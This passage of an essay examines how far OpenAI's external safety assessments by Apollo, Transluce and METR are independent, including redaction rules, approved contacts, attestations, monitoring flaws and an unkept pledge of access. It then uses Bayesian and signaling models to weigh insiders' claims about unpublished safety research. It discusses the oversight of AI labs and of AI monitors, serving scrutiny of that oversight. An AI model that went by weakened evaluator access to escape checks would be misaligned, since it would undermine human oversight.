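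Goodfire's role looks more like a service to OpenAI. Mowshowitz compared it to contract work, though he welcomed the extra help. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If so, Goodfire evidently values its independence, but it still has a commercial relationship to protect.

### Redactions and approved contacts

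OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information before they publish. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both organisations may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

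Those rights improve on an earlier arrangement, in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the two groups could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

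The rules about whom assessors may talk to are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees who may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee with a complaint about safety testing would probably hesitate to approach assessors under that rule, especially after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR.

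### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms that it is true, in what is called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in October, Apollo can look for the monitor's logs and publish the information if they confirm it. If Apollo can't find the logs, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to leave out the engineer's statement, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

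The rule spares readers from judging hearsay from an unnamed engineer, and the company will find it harder to disown an attested statement later. A false attested statement about catastrophic risk might also breach SB 53.

Under this rule, the staff statements that reach the public may be more favourable than the ones Apollo heard, because OpenAI has good reason to attest that a monitor worked and some reason to hesitate over one that failed. A refusal to attest is only a weak warning sign, because OpenAI might also refuse when it is unsure of the facts or wants to protect a trade secret. How much readers learn will depend on whether Apollo can say what a missing statement was about, not just that it is missing.

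### The September pledge

The agreements also made it possible to check a pledge by Altman. On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, he said that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Nine weeks later, Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz noted that the assessors' stays are short, that none of them can read the company's Slack, and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has not kept the pledge, at least in this first round.

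The assessors had publicly set a higher standard. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, argues that outside testers need the same access as employees, because problems such as the Hugging Face attack arise long before a model is finished. METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's main criticisms rest on terms that the assessors published. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed.

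Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed at the same time, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors needed to, given what Altman had promised. Both men have a grievance, but the published terms support their claim that OpenAI was offering less than it had promised.

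Anthropic has promised more than OpenAI, even with the exclusions in its arrangement, because it told its staff to share information with METR, while OpenAI's staff need approval to speak to its assessors. Outsiders can't yet tell how well the arrangement works in practice. McCandlish said METR's November assessment was separate from the embedded programme, and the programme itself seems to have produced no public findings.

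OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Labs also reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals.

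None of this explains why Altman promised employee-like access in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement it signed at the end of that month. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI did not mention the earlier pledge. Outsiders will be able to check OpenAI's promise to deepen the relationships, because Transluce plans a second, broader assessment in early 2027 and has said it will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

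## How far a statement should move an outsider's estimate

Few claims about unpublished safety work will reach a court or an embedded assessor, so outsiders mostly have to decide how much to believe people whose statements they can't check. A standard rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate, and economists have studied when a speaker with something to gain will say anything informative.

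### Bayes' rule and a leader's claim

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics paper on modelling information, uses this ratio and calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. A neutral signal has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

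A statement's weight as evidence depends only on how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false, so a statement that is unlikely in both cases can still be strong evidence. Suppose an employee has a 2% chance of saying publicly that her lab cancelled a safety project if it did, and a 0.1% chance if it didn't. Hearing her say so multiplies the odds that the lab cancelled the project by 20.

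Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% estimate that at least half of a lab's catastrophic-risk research is unpublished. This figure and the probabilities that follow are invented for illustration. The lab's chief executive then says on a podcast that much of this research is unpublished. If a leader would say this with probability 60% when at least half is unpublished and 50% when less than half is, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.51, and the estimate rises from 30% to 34%.

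If a lab's published safety record looks thin, its chief executive would like people to believe in a large unpublished programme whether or not one exists. The chief executive's statement should therefore move an outsider's estimate only slightly, even though the chief executive surely knows the answer.

### Why cheap talk carries little information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. The sender could name the exact number, but in equilibrium he in effect reports only which range it falls in. In one sense, his reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

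Suppose outsiders think the unpublished share of a lab's safety work is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the lab's leader would like them to believe a share 10 points higher than the truth. If he gave exact figures, he would inflate them and outsiders would learn to discount them. But he can still credibly say "a little" for shares below 30% and "a lot" for shares above it. Outsiders would then guess 15% when they hear "a little" and 65% when they hear "a lot". A leader whose true share is exactly 30% wants them to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either guess, so he has no preference between the phrases. Leaders with higher shares prefer "a lot", and those with lower shares prefer "a little".

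If the leader wants outsiders to overestimate by 20 points, the dividing line drops to 10%, so he says "a lot" whenever the true share is above half and 80% of the time when it is below half. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, close to the 1.2 in the example. If he wants them to overestimate by 25 points or more, nothing he says is informative.

Real lab leaders are somewhat more constrained than this, because employees may contradict them and investors can sue over some false statements. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory assumes either that speakers can say anything or that they can withhold information but never lie. Lab leaders fall between these two cases. A ratio of 1.2 could therefore be slightly too low for a precise claim, but it seems about right for "much of our research is unpublished".

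### A researcher's denial

Next, a safety researcher at the same lab writes on a forum that the lab publishes most of its catastrophic-risk research, much as Leo Gao wrote about OpenAI. Suppose a researcher would write this with probability 10% if at least half of that research is unpublished, and 40% if less than half is. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so the odds that at least half is unpublished fall from 0.51 to 0.13, and the estimate falls from 34% to 11%.

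The 10% allows for a researcher who is loyal or mistaken, or who defines catastrophic-risk research unusually narrowly. The 40% isn't higher because most researchers who could truthfully say this wouldn't bother to post it. The denial is stronger evidence than the leader's claim because the researcher has less to gain from it and knows what his colleagues are working on. Those colleagues can also read the post and correct it.

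A speaker's reputation also matters. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, points out that people who expect to deal with the same audience repeatedly may report accurately now so that others will believe them later. A researcher who has posted on the same forum for years is in that position, but someone who resigns, makes one statement and leaves the industry needs another way to be believed.

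Spence's answer was a costly signal, and his main example was education. He imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second group y/2. The employer can't see which group an applicant belongs to, so he pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5, a worker from the first group would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, so he does better taking the wage of 1 without it. A worker from the second group would have 1.25 left, so he gets the education. The employer can then identify the better workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would work.

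A signal like this works only if sending it is harder for the people it is meant to exclude. If education were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence counted time and psychological strain as costs, so a sacrifice need not involve money. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to criticise OpenAI. That is persuasive because someone only pretending to be worried would find the loss much harder to accept. A researcher so sought after that no lab would dismiss her risks little by criticising her employer, so her criticism is a weaker signal.

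### Statements against interest

A statement can also be credible because it harms the speaker. US courts admit some statements of this kind despite the rule against hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, the philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates how much interests matter with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the papers sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

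If half the drugs in each group were bad, 50 of every 100 company studies would concern bad drugs. Only five of the 100 reached an unfavourable conclusion, so at least 45 of the 50 bad drugs didn't receive one. A good drug was therefore at most 1.11 times as likely as a bad one to avoid an unfavourable conclusion. For the non-profit studies, the same calculation gives a maximum of 4.2. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the companies may have sponsored research on more promising drugs. But if it explains much of the gap, a company's favourable conclusion is almost no evidence that a drug is good, though one of its rare unfavourable conclusions could be very strong evidence that a drug is bad.

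A speaker's interests are hard to work out because a remark can embarrass an employer and still suit the speaker. Gao's remark about the shortage of research on existential risk may have done both. An outsider who misjudges the speaker's interests will give a self-serving statement as much weight as a confession.

### Whether strangers deserve trust by default

Some philosophers would object to starting from suspicion. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge, who holds that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley similarly thinks it reasonable to let others' opinions influence us even when we have no particular evidence that they are reliable. One reason for this view is that nobody, and certainly no child, seems to have checked enough statements to establish that people are generally truthful. If trust required such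 checking, we would be entitled to believe very little.

Inductivists reply that trust does have to come from experience. Goldman tentatively suggests that a child might have enough experience. When an adult talks about the cat, the child can see both the cat and the adult looking at it, so the child learns early on that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the two sides disagree about why a bare statement from a complete stranger should have a likelihood ratio above 1. This disagreement matters much less for AI labs, because outsiders nearly always know something about the speaker. Goldman imagines someone in a parked car with his eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may believe the man at first, but he should stop if he opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. Burge and Foley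 can agree on this, because the blindfold is a strong reason not to believe him. When a product engineer describes a safety team he never worked with, outsiders should ask how much he could see, whatever they think about default trust.

Default trust also doesn't help when speakers contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled to believe both. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use in that case: the speakers' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each speaker, the speakers' interests, and their past record. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to think the expert has them. An outsider can't read a lab's unpublished results, but she can find out whether the speaker's job involved reading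 them.

### A second colleague agrees

Suppose a second researcher from the same team replies to the forum post and agrees with it. If he is mostly drawing on the same knowledge as the first, the outsider would be wrong to treat his agreement as fresh evidence with the same ratio of 0.25, which would lower her estimate from 11% to 3%.

Goldman's proof shows how much the second statement should count. The probability that both researchers deny the claim is the probability that the first denies it, multiplied by the probability that the second denies it given that the first has. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore the first researcher's ratio multiplied by a second one, which compares how likely the colleague is to join in when the claim is true and when it is false. If he is equally likely to join in either way, the second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such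 a person a non-discriminating reflector. He could agree only 40% of the time and still add nothing, as long as that rate was the same whether the claim was true or false.

Suppose the colleague has a little knowledge of his own, and would agree with probability 64% if at least half of the research is unpublished and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, so his agreement lowers the estimate from 11% to 9%. It would lower the estimate further if he had worked on different projects, or if he had looked for counterexamples before agreeing. Goldman allows for both kinds of second opinion, those formed independently and those formed by testing the first.

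The logician John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent unless they had evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. That seems even more likely inside a company, where two researchers may both be repeating what a manager said at a team meeting.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that non-independent opinions can sometimes add something. They might do so through the choice of whom to follow. If the second researcher had heard conflicting accounts from several colleagues and sided with the colleague he had usually found reliable, his agreement would be some evidence about who was right. But then he would be more likely to agree when the account was true, so his ratio would no longer be 1 and Goldman's calculation would still apply. An outsider should therefore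 ask how a person came to agree before dismissing the agreement as repetition.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that it is valuable both for experts to make up their minds autonomously and for them to have different perspectives. Two alignment researchers on one team might each think carefully and still miss the same unpublished work elsewhere in the company, so a researcher from the team that tests models for biological risks would be a better second witness.

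### When a lab's silence is bad news

Silence can also be evidence. Suppose ten labs have run the same safety test and each got a different score from 1 to 10. Publishing is free, nobody can publish a false score, and everyone knows that every lab has a score. If all ten stayed silent, outsiders would estimate each lab's score at the average, 5.5, so the labs with 6 or more would gain by publishing. The estimate for the remaining labs would then fall to 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish, followed by the lab with 3 and then the lab with 2. Only the worst lab has nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

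Milgrom proved a general version of this, in which a salesman can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) is the other founding paper, and Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

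Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. An outsider could apply this to a company that answers its critics with a list of five safety papers. The list is good evidence about those five papers, but any paper left off it is probably no more impressive than the weakest one listed.

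Inferring the worst from a lab's silence is usually a mistake, because publishing takes resources. A lab might stay silent even if publishing took none. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that firms with good products may not disclose their quality because better-informed customers would intensify price competition. This could be one reason for a lab not to publish safety comparisons with its rivals, even ones it would win.

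Outsiders also often don't know whether the lab has anything to disclose. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left to others the case where the buyer can't. Dye (1985) took up that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. If some managers have no information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

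*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) gives a formula for the probability that a silent seller has nothing to report. Suppose 50 of 100 labs have run a particular test, with scores spread evenly from bad to good. In this model, the labs with the worst 41% of scores hide them. About 21 labs are then hiding a result and 50 have none, so a silent lab has a 29% chance of hiding one. If 90 labs have run the test, silence looks worse, so only the labs with the worst 24% of scores hide them. About 22 labs are then hiding a result and 10 have none, so the chance that a silent lab is hiding one rises to 68%.

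A lab's silence about a test is more informative when a rule requires labs to run it, even if they don't have to publish the results. Outsiders don't know which labs have results from the unpublished research that interests them most, such as methods for controlling superintelligence, so silence about that research is weak evidence.

A lab's later disclosures can also reveal that it had been withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers a case in which investors learn bad news on their own, and managers then release information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared. The managers must have been withholding that information. Likewise, if a lab answers a damaging leak with a reassuring internal test dated three months earlier, outsiders learn both the result and that the lab had withheld it.

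### The silence of twenty leavers

The calculation for silence is slightly different because each person decides separately whether to speak. Suppose 20 safety researchers have left a lab and none has complained publicly that its unpublished catastrophic-risk work is thin. Suppose also that each would have complained with probability 5% if the work were thin, and that none would have if it were ample. The chance that all 20 stay silent is then 0.95^20, or about 36%, if the work is thin, and 100% if it is ample. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.36, so an outsider who began with a 30% chance that the work was thin should lower it to 13%.

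Now suppose that exit agreements and fear of dismissal cut the chance that each would speak from 5% to 1%. There would then be an 82% chance that all 20 stayed silent even if the work were thin. Their silence would be much weaker evidence, lowering the estimate only from 30% to 26%.

Both figures depend on the 20 deciding independently. If all 20 signed the same agreement, they may all be quiet for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that the agreement silences everyone, and otherwise each speaks with probability 5%. The probability that nobody speaks when the work is thin is then 68%, nearly twice the original figure.

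A single complaint is also not conclusive, because people who left angry or never saw the work might complain even if it were ample. If each leaver had a 1% chance of complaining when the work was ample and a 5% chance when it was thin, one complaint among the 20 would multiply the odds that the work was thin by only 2.3. Three complaints would multiply them by about 62, provided the three people hadn't influenced one another.

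### Which statements deserve to move an estimate

A statement should move an estimate a lot only if the speaker would have been much less likely to make it if it were false. It should count for more when it is specific, checkable, first-hand, made at some sacrifice by the speaker, and independent of what the listener has already heard.

A specific statement, such as a headcount, rules out more possibilities than a vague one. But anyone can invent a number, so a specific claim is much better evidence if somebody could check it while the speaker still cares about the result. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which only astronomers can judge now but anyone in the street will be able to judge on the day. Speakers can build up a record as their claims become checkable, and Goldman thinks such records may be a layperson's best guide. The records have to concern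 similar claims, though. An adviser who was right that a lab had run a certain test hasn't shown that he can estimate the size of its research programme.

First-hand knowledge matters because even a modest chance that the speaker lacks it limits a statement's likelihood ratio. Suppose an informed employee would make a statement 40% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 20. An uninformed employee would repeat it as office gossip 20% of the time either way. If there is a 10% chance that the speaker is uninformed, the ratio falls to 10. If there is a 50% chance, it falls below 3, and it would rise only to 3 if informed employees never made the statement when it was false.

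A personal loss makes a statement stronger evidence when an insincere speaker would find it harder to accept than a sincere one, as in Spence's signaling model. The speaker has to incur the loss by speaking, as Kokotajlo did, and not just by leaving. Independence between speakers doesn't make a single statement stronger, but it determines whether the next one adds anything.

Few real statements meet all five conditions, but meeting some can make up for missing others. A friend's private remark may be reliable if she ran the project, even though she sacrificed nothing by making it. Nothing makes up for a lack of first-hand knowledge, however. If a speaker had no way of knowing how much unpublished work there was, the statement isn't good evidence about it, no matter how detailed it is or what the speaker sacrificed to make it.

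### If the inputs are guesses

The inputs to this calculation are guesses, since nobody knows whether a researcher would deny a claim 10% of the time or 30%, so the result is less precise than it looks. But anyone who becomes more or less confident after hearing a denial has made the same kind of guess without writing it down. Writing the guesses down makes it possible to see how much each one matters. The table shows the estimated probability that at least half of the lab's catastrophic-risk research is unpublished, with one input changed at a time.

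| What changes | After the leader's claim | After the researcher's denial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 11% |
| The outsider starts at 10% | 12% | 3% |
| The outsider starts at 50% | 55% | 23% |
| The outsider starts at 70% | 74% | 41% |
| The leader would claim it 50% of the time either way | 30% | 10% |
| The leader would claim it only 30% of the time if it were false | 46% | 18% |
| The researcher would deny it 20% of the time if it were true | 34% | 20% |
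| The researcher would deny it 30% of the time if it were true | 34% | 28% |

The final estimate ranges from 3% to 41%, mostly because of where the outsider started, so the objection is correct that the 11% means little by itself. In every row, though, the two statements together lower the estimate. With the original ratios, only someone who started at 77% or higher would still think the claim more likely than not after hearing both. It is more useful to argue about the ratio than about the final percentage, because people who can't agree on a starting point can often agree on roughly how much a statement should count.

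The direction of the update can change if two inputs are both wrong. If the leader were twice as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false, and the researcher half as likely to deny it, the two statements would cancel and the estimate would return to 30%. A suspicious outsider might think that a lab with a lot to hide would encourage its staff to deny it. If the researcher's denial were 50% likely when the claim was true and 40% likely when it was false, it would raise the estimate from 34% to 39%. Those likelihoods are hard to believe for a researcher who volunteers awkward facts about his employer in the same discussion, but quite plausible for a statement that the press office drafted.

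The last row of the table could describe an ordinary misunderstanding, such as one over whether work on biological weapons counts as catastrophic-risk research. A sincere denial would then be nearly as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Asking the researcher what he counts as catastrophic-risk research would help the outsider more than hearing a second colleague agree with him.
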